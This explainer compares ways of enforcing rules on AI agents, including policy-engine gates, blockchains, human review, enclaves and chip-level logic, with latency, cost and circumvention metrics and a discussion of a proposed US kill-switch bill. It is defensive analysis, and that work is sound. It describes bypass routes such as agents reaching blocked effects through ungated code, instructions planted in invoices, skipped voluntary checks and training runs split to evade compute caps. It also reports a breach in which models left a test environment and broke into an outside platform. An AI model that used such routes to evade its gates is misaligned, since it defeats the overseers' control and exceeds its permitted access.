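# Enforcing rules on AI systems: software checks, blockchains, human review, enclaves and hardware logic compared

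## What it means to enforce a rule on an AI system

Rule enforcement for AI systems is a field between computer security and AI governance. It deals with what happens when a system is about to do something that its owner, a regulator or a treaty forbids. Such rules may limit which accounts a system can pay, which files it can open, or how much computation its developer can use to train it. A written rule constrains an AI system only if something blocks the forbidden action. Engineers and policymakers have proposed five ways to do this: ordinary software checks, blockchains, human review, enclaves (protected areas inside a processor) and fixed hardware logic. These differ in how quickly they produce a decision, how far they scale, how hard they are to bypass and what can be proved from their records.

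Much of the present concern is with AI agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a large language model plus the software that runs it in a loop of planning a step, acting with the available tools and observing the outcome. The model produces only text, and the software around it, called the harness, turns that text into actions. A request in that text to use a tool, such as a transfer function with a recipient and an amount, is a tool call. No money moves until a program carries out the call, and an enforcement mechanism works between the request and its execution.

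### Rule, detection, penalty and gate

Suppose a company forbids its AI purchasing agent to pay any account missing from the list of approved suppliers. The sentence in the policy manual is the rule. A nightly program that compares the day's payments with the list is detection, and it finds a bad payment only after the money has gone. If the company then dismisses a manager, or a regulator fines the company, that is a penalty. A gate is a checkpoint where every payment order must be approved or blocked before it can reach the bank.

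People use the word "enforcement" for all of these, which causes confusion, because only the gate prevents anything directly. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes prevention from detection by timing. A policy engine that evaluates an action before it runs can block it. One that reads the logs afterwards can raise an alarm, support an audit and profile an agent's behaviour, but it cannot satisfy a regulation that requires prevention. Sometimes an organisation can only detect violations. For example, a firm that rents an agent from an outside supplier may get the logs but have no way to intervene.

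People often follow rules because they fear penalties such as dismissal. Penalties mostly don't deter AI agents in this way. Reid and colleagues point out that an agent's identity is transient and that deterrents such as dismissal or liability do not apply to it. A fine still reaches the company that runs the agent, and the company may respond by building a gate, but the fine then prevents violations only as well as the gate does.

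*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes the gate as a cycle of intercepting, evaluating and committing. When an agent proposes a tool call *t* in state *s*, the monitor suspends the call and computes the state it would lead to, *s′* = Δ(*s*, *t*), where Δ is a function that predicts the effect of a call. A policy Π then assigns *s′* either Allow or Block. On Allow, the tool runs and *s′* becomes the new state. On Block, the monitor discards *s′*, the state stays as it was, and the agent receives feedback so that it can try something else. For example, if a rule caps payments to any one supplier at €50,000 a day and a supplier has already received €45,000, the monitor blocks a call to pay another €8,000 because the total would reach €53,000, though the same payment would be harmless on another day. Security engineers call such a device a reference monitor,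 a concept that goes back to the early 1970s.

A gate's position determines which operations it can detect and which effects it can block, as *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) observes. *AgentBouncer* (2026) places its gate at the system calls, the requests that a running program makes to the operating system. A gate there can catch a harmful step hidden inside an innocent-looking tool, but it presumably has more difficulty distinguishing a supplier's invoice from any other file. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* adds a warning that applies to gates in general: an agent that can write and run its own code may achieve a blocked effect by a route that has no gate.

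One remedy is to withhold what the agent would need to act without the monitor. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), the monitor can attach the credential (the password or token a service requires) to a web request after approving it. An agent that never holds the credential gains little by avoiding the monitor, provided it cannot find another copy.

Some rules are hard to enforce even with a well-placed gate. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) lists four features of agents that strain the older theory of such monitors: judgements about whether a rule applies may be wrong, effects may be irreversible, actions carry unlimited data, and untrusted content can steer what the agent proposes. For example, a gate can enforce a rule against paying unlisted accounts by checking a list, but enforcing a rule against emailing personal data to strangers requires recognising personal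 data, which the gate will sometimes get wrong.

### A law that leaves the mechanism open

A law can require AI companies to be able to shut down their models and still leave these questions open. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced one such bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), in the US House on 23 July 2026. According to Lieu's posted draft, the Department of Homeland Security would have to require large AI companies to maintain "a technical capability" to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend suspicious accounts or shut the model down. The duty would apply to systems whose development took more than $100 million worth of computing, and to companies that earned at least $500 million from such a system in the previous year.

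The bill's rule is that companies must keep the capability to shut down their systems. To detect violations, the bill would require companies to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the department would verify by audit or inspection that a company had obeyed an emergency order. Penalties would run up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violations of the emergency provisions. The draft leaves the gate almost entirely unspecified. The department would write the detailed requirements and publish voluntary standards for shutdown. Under the draft alone, a company could comply with a script that an administrator runs or a switch in the power supply. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* stresses that the company would carry out any order itself, since the government would get no access to its servers.

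There are reasons not to specify a technology in the statute: it would become outdated, and the systems covered differ a good deal. The drawback is that two companies could both comply while only one could still shut its model down after an intruder had taken over an administrator's account. The power is also more an emergency measure than a check on individual actions, because the Secretary of Homeland Security may issue an order only after determining that an incident has occurred.

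Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told Reason that the government was "very unlikely" to be able to use such a law immediately against cyber intrusions (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026). Lieu cites an episode in June 2026, when an export-control directive from the Commerce Department led to two of Anthropic's models going offline. He writes that officials had to improvise with a trade instrument and had no option between doing nothing and a full shutdown. Lieu has a point about authority, but it does not resolve Thierer's doubt about speed. Nobody can settle that doubt from the text of the bill, because the answer depends on what each company builds.

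The bill's coverage is also a weakness, because it counts only incidents outside structured testing. The sponsors cite a July 2026 breach in which OpenAI's models left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Virtualization & Cloud Review (2026) notes, however, that the posted draft predates the public disclosure of that breach. The breach also began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out, so the law might not have covered it.

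The bill, H.R. 9917, has not become law. PolicyRisk's tracking page, *AI Kill Switch Act*, lists twelve cosponsors from both parties and no roll-call vote. Broadband Breakfast reported on 26 November 2026 that the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee and that Lieu was pressing for passage before the present Congress ends in early January. If it doesn't pass by then, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), a duty to keep a kill switch was still being discussed on 4 December, but lawmakers had not agreed on which ideas a final law would contain.

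### Two cases

Two invented cases, far apart in almost every respect, help to compare the mechanisms.

In Case A, a company's agents propose 200 supplier payments a second, or 17.28 million a day. Payments above a set limit need approval, and payments to accounts not on the company's list are forbidden. A single checker handling the payments one at a time would have five milliseconds for each. If one payment in a thousand exceeds the limit, 17,280 a day need approval. The company owns the agents, the gate and the money, and it wants the rules to hold. It must guard against faulty agents, dishonest employees and outsiders who plant instructions in an invoice.

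In Case B, several states agree to cap the computation that any one training run may use. Training is the process that produces a model by adjusting it to data, and developers measure its size in arithmetic operations. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* describes a separate US bill that defines an advanced system as one trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about 317 years to do that many. Ten thousand such chips, running continuously at full speed, would need less than twelve days. A training run in Case B therefore breaks the rule when its total exceeds the cap, after days or weeks, so a gate has to keep a running count of operations.

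The greater difference is that the state running the data centre is also the party bound by the cap, and it may have strong reasons to exceed the cap in secret. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today, but probably could after about five years of serious effort. Their assumptions are deliberately pessimistic. One is that developers will be able to spread a large run over many data centres with little loss of efficiency, in which case no single site would show the total. Verification in their sense means that states can assess each other's compliance and so detect violations. A device that halts the run goes further, and a state would probably find it harder to accept on its own soil.

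### Keys, signatures and chips

Several of the mechanisms rely on a few ideas from cryptography. One is the hash, a short string of fixed length that a program computes from a file of any size. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a completely different one. With a sound modern method, nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files that share a hash. Someone who kept yesterday's hash of a log can therefore tell whether today's copy is the same.

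An encryption key is a long number that locks or unlocks data. The simplest schemes use one secret key for both. Other schemes pair a private key, which the owner guards, with a public key, which anyone may have. The owner can use such a pair to create a digital signature, computed from a message and the private key. Anyone with the public key can then check that the signature was made with that private key for that exact message. In Case A, the gate could sign each payment order that it approves, and the bank could refuse orders without a valid signature. The signature would prove that someone used the key, but not that the decision was right or that the key was still under its owner's control.

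An AI accelerator is a chip that performs the arithmetic of neural networks, mostly multiplications of large tables of numbers, far faster than a general-purpose processor. Large training runs use thousands of these chips together. Harack and colleagues regard them as the most promising place for controls because chips, unlike data and algorithms, are physical objects. Firmware is the low-level software inside a device that starts it and directs its circuits. Manufacturers can usually update firmware, so somebody else may be able to alter it too.

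### The five mechanisms

In a software check, program code running on ordinary machines, usually between the agent and its tools, decides whether to allow an action. In *Sapien* (2026), a language model writes a policy before each task from the user's request and the tools' documentation, and an enforcer then tests every tool call against it. AgentBouncer uses a language model to judge whether each new request is necessary and safe, and stores the answers for repeated requests. Anyone who relies on such a check must trust the author of the rule and every administrator who could change the code or switch it off. If a model does the judging, they must also trust its judgement.

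A blockchain spreads the decision over many computers. Each runs the same smart contract, a program stored on the chain, and they agree on the result before it enters the common record. In Case A, the contract would control the supplier money, so only the contract could release it. No single administrator could then override the gate. This protection assumes that the operators of most of the participating computers, by whatever measure the chain uses, do not collude. It also still requires trusting the contract's author and anyone who supplies facts from outside the chain, such as the list of approved suppliers.

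In human review, a person approves or refuses the agent's actions, typically at an approval step that the harness builds into the agent's loop. A person can judge things that nobody wrote a rule for, such as whether an invoice makes sense. The company has to trust the reviewer to be competent, honest and attentive. It also has to trust the screen, because the system might execute something other than what the reviewer saw and approved. Sapien is designed to return refusals to the agent because passing them to the user would shift the burden of enforcement onto a person.

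An enclave can run the same code as a software check, but it runs it in an area of the processor that the machine's operator should be unable to read or change. Through remote attestation, the chip provides a signed statement about the code it has loaded, so a distant party can confirm that the agreed program is in place. In Case B, one state could in principle use this to check which counting program runs in another state's data centre. It would have to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the operator's word, and it may hesitate to do so if the manufacturer is in a rival country.

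With hardware logic, circuits block or allow an action according to a physical state that software cannot set, such as the position of a key switch or the value of a protected counter. The circuit may sit in the accelerator, on the board beside it or in the power supply. An accelerator with such a counter could stop after a fixed number of operations and wait for a new authorisation. This approach requires trust in the designers, the factory and anyone with physical access to the device. If firmware can change the state, the device is effectively a software check.

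### Why pure types are rare

Few real deployments rely on software alone, or on any other single mechanism. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) describes current practice as a combination of narrow permissions, spending caps, sandboxes (closed-off environments where a program can do little harm), content filters and human approval for irreversible actions. Even a simple software check depends on hardware, because the processor's memory protection keeps the agent's program from overwriting the program that checks it.

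Enforcement by blockchain alone is rarer still. A smart contract can withhold tokens on its own chain, but it cannot read an ordinary bank account or count operations in a data centre. Ordinary software has to report those facts to the chain and carry out the contract's decisions. People or devices also have to guard the signing keys, and someone has to decide when the contract needs replacing. If an agent can pay through the bank without waiting for the contract, the chain only keeps a record and does not enforce the rule, however many computers agree on that record.

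## How speed, scale, resistance and evidence are measured

A comparison of mechanisms needs criteria that two people would measure in the same way. If one engineer times only the program that evaluates the rule and another times the whole trip from agent to bank, they will get very different figures for the same gate.

### Decision latency

Decision latency is the time from a proposed action to the mechanism's binding answer. For a gate, it has three parts:

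*L* = *t*(observe) + *t*(decide) + *t*(commit)

Observing means intercepting the action and collecting the facts needed to evaluate the rule, such as the day's total for a supplier. Deciding means evaluating the rule. Committing means making the answer binding, for example by writing it to a log, obtaining a signature or waiting for other computers to agree. A benchmark that times only deciding will make any mechanism that commits slowly look faster than it is.

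*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* points out that a gate can check some rules before a task begins, such as whether an agent has a registered owner. Most other rules need only a few running values, so observation does not have to slow down as the agent's history grows.

When a monitor reacts to an action already under way, its observation, decision and stopping times must add up to less than the time until the harm becomes irreversible. For example, if a bank can recall a transfer for only ten minutes, a monitor that takes eleven minutes in total can detect the loss but not prevent it.

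The same delay can be trivial in one case and disqualifying in another. In Case B, ten thousand chips together perform 10¹⁹ operations a second. A monitor that stops the run an hour late lets through 3.6 × 10²² operations, or 0.36% of a cap of 10²⁵. The treaty could allow for that by setting the stopping point slightly lower. In Case A, 720,000 payments take place during an hour's delay.

Average response times hide slow decisions. Suppose a gate answers 98% of requests in one millisecond and the other 2% in half a second. The mean is about 11 milliseconds, although no request takes that long or close to it to answer. The 99th percentile, the time within which 99 out of 100 answers arrive, is half a second. If the delays are independent, an agent that makes 50 calls in one task has a 64% chance of getting at least one slow answer (1 − 0.98⁵⁰).

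A slow check can also lead to a wrong decision. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* recommends that a gate fail closed, blocking the action by default when a check times out. With a timeout of 100 milliseconds, the gate above would refuse 2% of all payments, including legitimate ones. If it failed open, it would let the same 2% through unchecked, and an attacker able to slow the gate down could raise that share. Failing closed is usually safer, but it can keep authorised people from using the system, which Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) counts as a security violation in itself. A latency figure should therefore be reported with the timeout and what the gate does when it expires.

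### Rule-change latency

Rule-change latency is the time from the approval of a corrected rule until the last gate stops applying the old one. The slowest gate determines it, so an average over sites is of little use. Suppose the company in Case A learns that an approved supplier is fraudulent, and the corrected list takes ten minutes to reach every gate. The gates decide 120,000 payments in that time, and any of them could go to the fraudster.

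Storing the results of earlier checks makes a gate faster but can make corrections slower. Saltzer and Schroeder advised scepticism towards such designs because the system must update every stored result when someone's authority changes. AgentBouncer's stored judgements raise the same concern. Unfinished tasks also complicate rule changes. If an owner withdraws access to a file while someone is using it, letting the user finish may expose the contents, but cutting the user off may ruin the work. People measuring rule-change latency need to agree on whether to count such tasks.

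A mechanism that makes decisions quickly can still be slow to correct. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* describes a design in which a policy change applies to all agents immediately. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip metering, and another four years to deploy it widely enough. Changing a rule fixed in a chip's circuits would presumably require a similar replacement cycle, whereas a signed message could change a limit stored on the chip as a number without that wait.

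### Throughput, cost and load

Scalability is how throughput and cost per decision change as the number of actions, systems and sites grows. Throughput is the number of decisions a mechanism can sustain per second. It can be high even when latency is poor, because a mechanism that takes a minute to answer may process thousands of requests together in that minute.

A simple formula gives the load:

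*N* = *λ* × *S*

Here *λ* is the number of requests arriving per second, *S* is the seconds of work each decision takes, and *N* is the average number of deciders kept busy. In Case A, 200 payments a second at five milliseconds each keep one software checker busy. If a language model needs half a second to judge each payment, the company needs 100 copies running at once. The 17,280 payments a day that need human approval arrive at 0.2 a second. At two minutes each, they keep 24 reviewers busy around the clock, which requires 72 people working eight-hour shifts without breaks. Sending every payment to a person would keep 24,000 reviewers busy at once.

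These numbers are minimums, because requests bunch together and a checker with no spare capacity never clears the queue. A latency figure therefore means little unless the load is stated with it. In the standard model of a single queue, with random arrivals and varying service times, the mean total time is 1/(*μ* − *λ*), where *μ* is the number of decisions per second the checker can make working without pause and *λ* is the number of requests arriving per second. A checker that averages four milliseconds per decision has a *μ* of 250. At 200 arrivals a second, the mean time including the wait is 20 milliseconds, five times the checking time, and the 99th percentile is about 92 milliseconds. At 240 arrivals a second, the mean rises to 100 milliseconds.

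Adding deciders helps only if they don't have to share information. Under the cap of €50,000 a day per supplier, two gates that both see a total of €45,000 could each approve another €4,000, and the supplier would receive €53,000. To prevent this, the gates must agree on the total before they commit, which takes time. According to *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, most rules can tolerate slightly outdated shared data, but the most sensitive ones may need strict agreement.

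Cost per decision is the fixed cost divided by the number of decisions, plus the cost of each additional decision. A reviewer who costs €30 an hour and spends two minutes on a payment adds €1 per review, or €17,280 a day in Case A. The total should also include the cost of correcting mistakes. If a gate wrongly blocks one payment in 10,000, somebody has to resolve 1,728 blocked payments a day.

### Where the attacker stands

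Circumvention resistance is how hard it is for a given attacker to make a forbidden action take effect. It depends on the attacker, since a lock that keeps out a stranger may not stop the person who installed it. Anderson (1972) made this distinction for the US Air Force in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, noting that barriers around a computer keep outsiders away but do not stop a malicious user with legitimate access. Anderson also worried that a manufacturer's staff could leave a hidden way in. With AI agents, the governed model is another possible attacker.

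| Position | What the attacker already has | Case A: supplier payments | Case B: training cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governed model | The tools its harness offers and any code it can run | A faulty purchasing agent | Seldom relevant, since people start the run |
| User | A valid account and the right to assign tasks | An employee who favours a relative's firm | An engineer who submits an oversized job |
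| Operator | Administrator rights and access to the machines | The company's own administrator | The data centre's staff, acting under orders |
| Outsider | Whatever the system accepts from strangers | A sender who plants instructions in an invoice | An intruder who uses the chips without permission |
| Manufacturer | Control over the design before delivery | The vendor of the gate's software | The chip designer or the factory |
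| State | Laboratories, legal power over firms, and time | Beyond what most companies plan for | The party bound by the cap |

An attacker's resources are a separate matter from its position. Ansari sorts attackers of AI chips by resources into commercial firms, well-funded non-state groups, and states. A firm would mostly look for weaknesses in firmware or licensing logic. A state could have a specialist laboratory physically alter a chip, but doing that to thousands of chips would not be worth the cost, even for a state. Ansari considers a compromised supply chain the more serious threat, because one hidden change during design or manufacturing affects a whole production run. A resistance figure should therefore separate the one-off cost of an attack from the cost of each repetition. If altering one chip costs €20,000 (an invented figure), altering ten thousand costs €200 million, while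 a flaw built in at the factory costs nothing extra per chip.

Saltzer and Schroeder discuss an older measure, the work factor, which compares the work needed to defeat a mechanism with the attacker's resources. For example, the 456,976 possible four-letter passwords may be enough against someone typing guesses at a terminal, but a computer that tries a million a second gets through them all in under half a second. They add that nobody can calculate the work factor for many mechanisms. Where no systematic attack works, the attacker has to wait for a hardware fault or search for a programming error, and how long that will take can't be reliably predicted.

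Tests provide limited evidence of resistance. Anderson wrote that if a "tiger team" hired to break into a system failed, one could conclude only that the system's security was unknown. A successful break-in is more informative. If a team breaks in with €50,000 worth of effort, the system's resistance to attackers in that position is at most €50,000.

A system's resistance to an attacker is the cost of that attacker's cheapest route to the forbidden effect, whether or not the route is gated. In symbols, *R*(*a*) = min *c*(*r*, *a*), where *c*(*r*, *a*) is the cost to attacker *a* of using route *r*, and the minimum runs over all such routes. Suppose a dishonest employee could spend €1 million to defeat the payment gate, €50,000 to bribe an administrator, or €500 to use an old payment portal that is still open and has no gate. The resistance is €500. Making the gate ten times stronger would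 not change that, but closing the portal would raise it to €50,000. A buyer can therefore learn little about a system's resistance from a long encryption key or an expensive chip alone.

The resistance a mechanism needs depends on what the attacker stands to gain. Ansari proposes that getting round the mechanism should cost firms and non-state groups more than complying with the rule, and that tampering by states should leave evidence inspectors can find. The standard for states seems sensible for a treaty, though it means partly giving up on preventing tampering by states, which are the subject of Case B.

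### The reference monitor

Anderson's report set three requirements for a reference monitor. It must be tamper-proof, because nobody can rely on a check that an attacker has altered. It must always be invoked, because any program that may skip the check becomes part of the security machinery and has to meet the same standards. And it must be small enough to analyse and test completely, since otherwise nobody knows whether it works in all cases.

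Anderson showed how a commercial system of the time, a Honeywell computer running the GCOS III operating system, failed. A hardware register confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But to read or write data on a device, the program had to call on the operating system, most of which ran with that check suspended, so the monitor was not always invoked. If the operating system itself counted as the monitor, it was far too big to verify, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions. Several successful break-ins had already shown that the system could be tampered with.

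Complete mediation is Saltzer and Schroeder's term for the requirement to check every access. They apply it to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation. In Case A, the gate would fail this test if it let payments through unchecked while restarting after an update. They also ask for a foolproof way to identify the source of every request, without which the gate may apply one agent's rules to another.

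Some modern gates meet these requirements better than others. A short program that compares an account number with a list can be small enough to verify, but a language model acting as judge cannot be verified, because nobody can test its response to every possible input. It may still be the best judge available for rules about meaning, but confidence in it has to come from testing a sample of inputs.

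The requirement that the monitor always be invoked also rules out voluntary checks. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* distinguishes enforced compliance, where no action can run without passing the policy engine, from voluntary compliance, where the agent is expected to call the engine but can skip it. In the commercial implementation it describes, agents call the engine before each step. This counts as enforcement only if the surrounding software makes the call unavoidable.

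A system can meet all three requirements and still have gaps. Anderson's concept assumes that the system has correctly identified its users, guards and locks protect the equipment, communications are secure and the hardware works. In Case B, the operator controls the building, so the assumption about physical protection does not hold.

### Rules that a monitor cannot enforce

Some rules are out of reach even for a perfect monitor. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), considered monitors that watch a program step by step and halt it when the next step would break the rule. Such a monitor sees only what has happened so far in one run, and from this Schneider derived three conditions on the rule:

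1. Each run must comply or fail by itself, without comparison with other possible runs.
2. Once the steps so far have broken the rule, no later step can repair the violation.
3. Every violation must show after a finite number of steps.

Rules that meet these conditions are safety properties. Informally, they require that some specified bad thing never happens.

One of Schneider's example rules forbids a program from sending a message after it has read a file. The monitor starts in a state that allows sending and moves to a second state when the program reads a file. It then halts any attempt to send. The monitor needs to store only whether the program has read a file, but ordinary access permissions can't express this rule because they allow or forbid reading and sending separately.

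The rule that nobody may be denied a resource forever, for example, is unenforceable. However long someone has waited, they might still get access at the next step, so the monitor can never establish that the rule has been broken. In Case A, the rule that every approved invoice must eventually be paid has the same form.

A rule with a deadline, such as "pay within 30 days", is a safety property because the violation is plain on day 31, but a monitor still cannot enforce it. Schneider's conditions are necessary for enforceability but not sufficient. In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), Basin, Jugé and colleagues explain why by separating actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. A monitor can enforce a rule that nobody may log in for three time units after a failed attempt, because it can block the login, even though it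 cannot prevent the failed attempt or speed up the clock. It cannot enforce a rule that a delivery must follow a request within three time units, because the passing of time breaks the rule and a monitor cannot stop time. A rule is enforceable only if every violation comes about through an action that the monitor can block.

*More Enforceable Security Policies* studies more powerful monitors, which can also insert actions of their own or suppress single actions without halting the program. In Case A, such a monitor could pay a late invoice itself if it had the credentials and the money was available. That ability would also make it a more attractive target for attackers.

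The distinction also matters for Case B. A circuit inside the chip can enforce a cap on operations by blocking any operation beyond it. An inspector who estimates the computation from the electricity meter can only detect that the cap has been exceeded.

Basin and colleagues also require any monitor to stop every run that breaks the rule (soundness) and no run that complies (transparency). A gate that blocks everything is sound but useless. Any comparison therefore needs two error rates, the share of violations that a gate lets through and the share of legitimate actions that it refuses.

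### Coverage and what the records show

Coverage means both the share of routes to an effect that pass through the gate and the kinds of rule the gate can judge. Speed tables leave it out because latency can be measured only for actions that reach the gate, so actions that bypass it do not appear in the figures. Narrow coverage can even improve the figures, because a gate that skips difficult rules returns decisions faster.

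The share of accidental violations that a gate stops is roughly *q* × *d*, where *q* is the share of violations that reach the gate and *d* is the share of those that it recognises and blocks. For accidents, *q* depends on normal traffic, so if 98% of payments go through the gate and it catches 99% of the bad ones, it stops about 97% of accidental violations. This estimate does not hold against a deliberate attacker, who will send every forbidden payment through the ungated 2%. Coverage against attackers therefore depends on whether any ungated route is within their means.

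Ansari gives examples of such routes around training caps. A cloud provider's records do not show computation on a developer's own machines or at other providers. According to an analysis Ansari cites, the training of BLOOM, an open language model that took 5.8 × 10²³ operations, could have appeared as 58 separate runs of 10²² each. Every provider's gate could then be fast and correct for its own share while the total broke the rule. The rule itself can also be too narrow. Fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model with further training, typically needs less than 1% of the original computation, so a cap on single runs may not cover it.

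In Case A, the company can check the gate's coverage by comparing the bank's statement with the gate's log. Any payment without a matching approval bypassed the gate, but the comparison cannot reveal a bypass that nobody has used yet. In Case B, inspectors would need an inventory of chips and an estimate of how heavily each one was used.

The same comparison gives a first measure of evidentiary completeness, the degree to which the records show every relevant decision, unaltered and with the information needed to judge it. An auditor can measure this by submitting a known set of test actions, including some that the gate should refuse, and counting how many of the decisions can be reconstructed from the records alone.

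## Software checks: rules evaluated in ordinary code

The simplest gate to build is an ordinary program, which engineers call a policy engine, that compares each proposed action with a set of rules. It usually keeps the rules apart from the agent's code, so the company can correct a rule without rebuilding the agent. Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud provider, made one generally available in March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). A month later, Microsoft released a free toolkit that contains another.

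### One payment through a policy engine

Suppose a purchasing agent in Case A has read an invoice and proposes to pay the supplier €8,000. Its harness produces a tool call with the account number, the amount and the invoice number. The call goes first to a gateway, a program that relays requests between agents and tools, which holds the call while the policy engine decides whether to allow it. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes the company's gateway as sitting outside the agent's code and checking every request that passes through it before the tool runs.

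The engine next has to establish who is making the request. A purchasing manager may give a task to a planning agent, which hands part of it to a payment agent. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, argues that the engine should check this whole chain and allow only what every member may do. If the manager may spend up to €20,000 and the planning agent may deal only with office suppliers, the payment agent can pay office suppliers up to €20,000. An engine that checked only the payment agent's permissions would miss both limits.

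The engine also collects the facts that the rule needs, such as the supplier list, the day's total and any approval on file. Then it evaluates the rule, which in readable form might be:

```
ALLOW a payment when
    the account is on the approved supplier list, and
    paid today + payments in progress + this amount
        is at most €50,000 for this supplier, and
    the amount is within the approval limit,
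        or a person has approved this payment.
If only the approval is missing, ASK a reviewer.
Otherwise BLOCK.
```

If the supplier has received €30,000 today, nothing else is in progress and the amount is within the approval limit, the engine allows the payment. The rule's last line makes the engine block anything the author did not foresee. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, AWS uses the same default and allows a request only if some rule permits it and no rule forbids it.

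An engine can also return other results. Tallam's design can narrow an agent's permissions, alter a request or defer it until some condition holds. In one of Tallam's examples, a bank's agent starts transfers for customers. The design requires explicit approval before each transfer takes effect, because nobody can quietly reverse an executed payment. The company in Case A makes too many payments to approve each one, so it requires approval only for those above its limit.

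Finally, the gateway releases the call or returns a refusal, and the engine logs the decision. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* recommends logging which version of the rules was in force, so an auditor can repeat the evaluation. That works only if the engine is deterministic, meaning the same inputs always give the same answer.

### Rules that depend on earlier steps

An engine can check an account against a list without a record of past actions, but it needs one to apply the daily cap. Schneider's rule against sending a message after reading a file also depends on earlier steps. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents: Policies on Paths* calls the sequence of an agent's steps its path, and argues that many violations that worry companies, such as leaks of confidential data, appear only in the path and not in any single step.

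The paper writes a rule as a function:

π(*A*, *P*, *a*, Σ) → [0, 1]

The check takes four inputs: the agent's identity *A*, the path so far *P*, the proposed action *a*, and Σ, a set of facts shared across all the company's agents. It returns the probability that the action breaks the rule. Ordinary access permissions are a special case that uses only *A* and the type of action. Σ matters when a violation involves more than one agent. For example, a bank may have to keep its traders from learning what its advisers know about pending deals, and an advisory agent could break this rule by delegating a task to a trading agent.

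To combine several rules, the paper calculates the probability that the action breaks at least one of them:

*v* = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ)

If 20 rules each return 5%, *v* is 64%, and the engine may block an action that no single rule would have stopped. The formula also assumes that the risks are independent. If all 20 rules react to the same odd detail in an invoice, the true probability could be close to 5%. According to the paper, rules can interact badly, and tools for managing this do not yet exist. Rules that return only yes or no mostly avoid the problem, and the paper's expectation is that these will probably be the large majority.

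Dogwood, a policy language AWS published in the summer of 2026, supports rules that depend on an agent's earlier steps. AWS's older language, Cedar, evaluates each request on its own. In one AWS example, an agent can transfer money only to an account whose balance it looked up earlier in the same session, which prevents it from paying an account number it made up.

Such rules are easy to get subtly wrong. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) recounts a case from AWS's announcement in which a rule caps total transfers at $5,000 and an agent requests three transfers of $2,000 at once. If the rule adds up completed transfers, the total is still zero when each request arrives, so all three go through and $6,000 leaves the account. If it adds up requests instead, the engine refuses the third. The two versions of the rule differ by one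 word. The pseudocode above includes payments in progress to avoid the same error. Counting requests can cause the opposite mistake, because a requested transfer that later failed would presumably still count toward the cap.

AWS's version also has limits that matter for Case A. A rule can use at most the past 24 hours of history and three history conditions, and one engine can hold up to 25 such rules. More importantly, the history covers only one session, and the caller supplies the session's identifier. According to AWS's documentation, a new session starts a new count. A cap of €50,000 per supplier across all the company's agents would therefore need a shared total kept elsewhere.

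Rules that refer to history are also harder to analyze. Automated reasoning tools can prove things about what a set of Cedar rules permits, but they don't support such rules. InfoQ reports that AWS built a separate language for this reason.

### Engines that an agent can skip

Companies often start by writing their rules into the agent's instructions. An agent told never to pay unlisted accounts will probably pay them less often, but nothing stops the payment if the agent misreads the instruction or follows a contrary one hidden in an invoice. Requiring the agent to call a policy engine before each step is better, but the agent can still break the rules if it is able to skip the call.

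If the only route to a tool runs through the rule engine, an agent cannot use the tool without passing the engine's checks. *Specifying AI-SDLC Processes* (Prifti, De Meo and Provetti, 2026) describes one way to do this for agents that write software. The engine issues a signed, single-use token after the required checks have approved a task, and the system rejects the task with an error if the agent has no valid token.

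Prifti and colleagues prove that, in any correctly formed set of rules, every execution follows a check. They also verified the core of the argument with a proof-checking program and ran 17 kinds of randomised test, each with a budget of 10,000 examples, without finding a violation. The guarantee holds only if the signing key stays secret, since anyone who steals it can forge tokens, and if the agent has no way to reach the tools without a token. The proof does not show that the rules are sensible or that the checks return the right verdict.

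They also compared written instructions with an enforced process on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. Agents given a bug-fixing method as written instructions did no better than agents given a bare prompt. Running the same method as a process with compulsory checks and corrections raised the success rate by 14 to 22 percentage points. The experiment measured how many bugs the agents fixed rather than how often they broke rules, so it is only indirect evidence about enforcement. It suggests that agents follow a procedure much less faithfully when it exists only as text.

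### How long a check takes

Evaluating fixed rules takes very little time. Tallam timed the core of a policy engine over 20,000 iterations with a 32-clause policy. Mean times ranged from 4.9 to 15.4 microseconds for chains of authority with different numbers of people and agents, and the 99th percentile stayed below 20 microseconds. A chain of one took 11.0 microseconds and a chain of four took 4.9, so something other than the amount of work, perhaps the state of the test machine, must have affected the results, and they are best read as order-of-magnitude estimates.

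Prifti and colleagues report that the whole governed path added 33.3 milliseconds to a task, more than 2,000 times Tallam's slowest mean. That path includes checks before and after execution, a token, a log and saved checkpoints from which work can resume. Tallam timed only the decision and simulated the agent and the systems that would carry it out. In Prifti and colleagues' system, evaluating a policy, verifying a set of rules, and issuing or checking a token each took less than 50 microseconds, so the two engines are not that different in speed.

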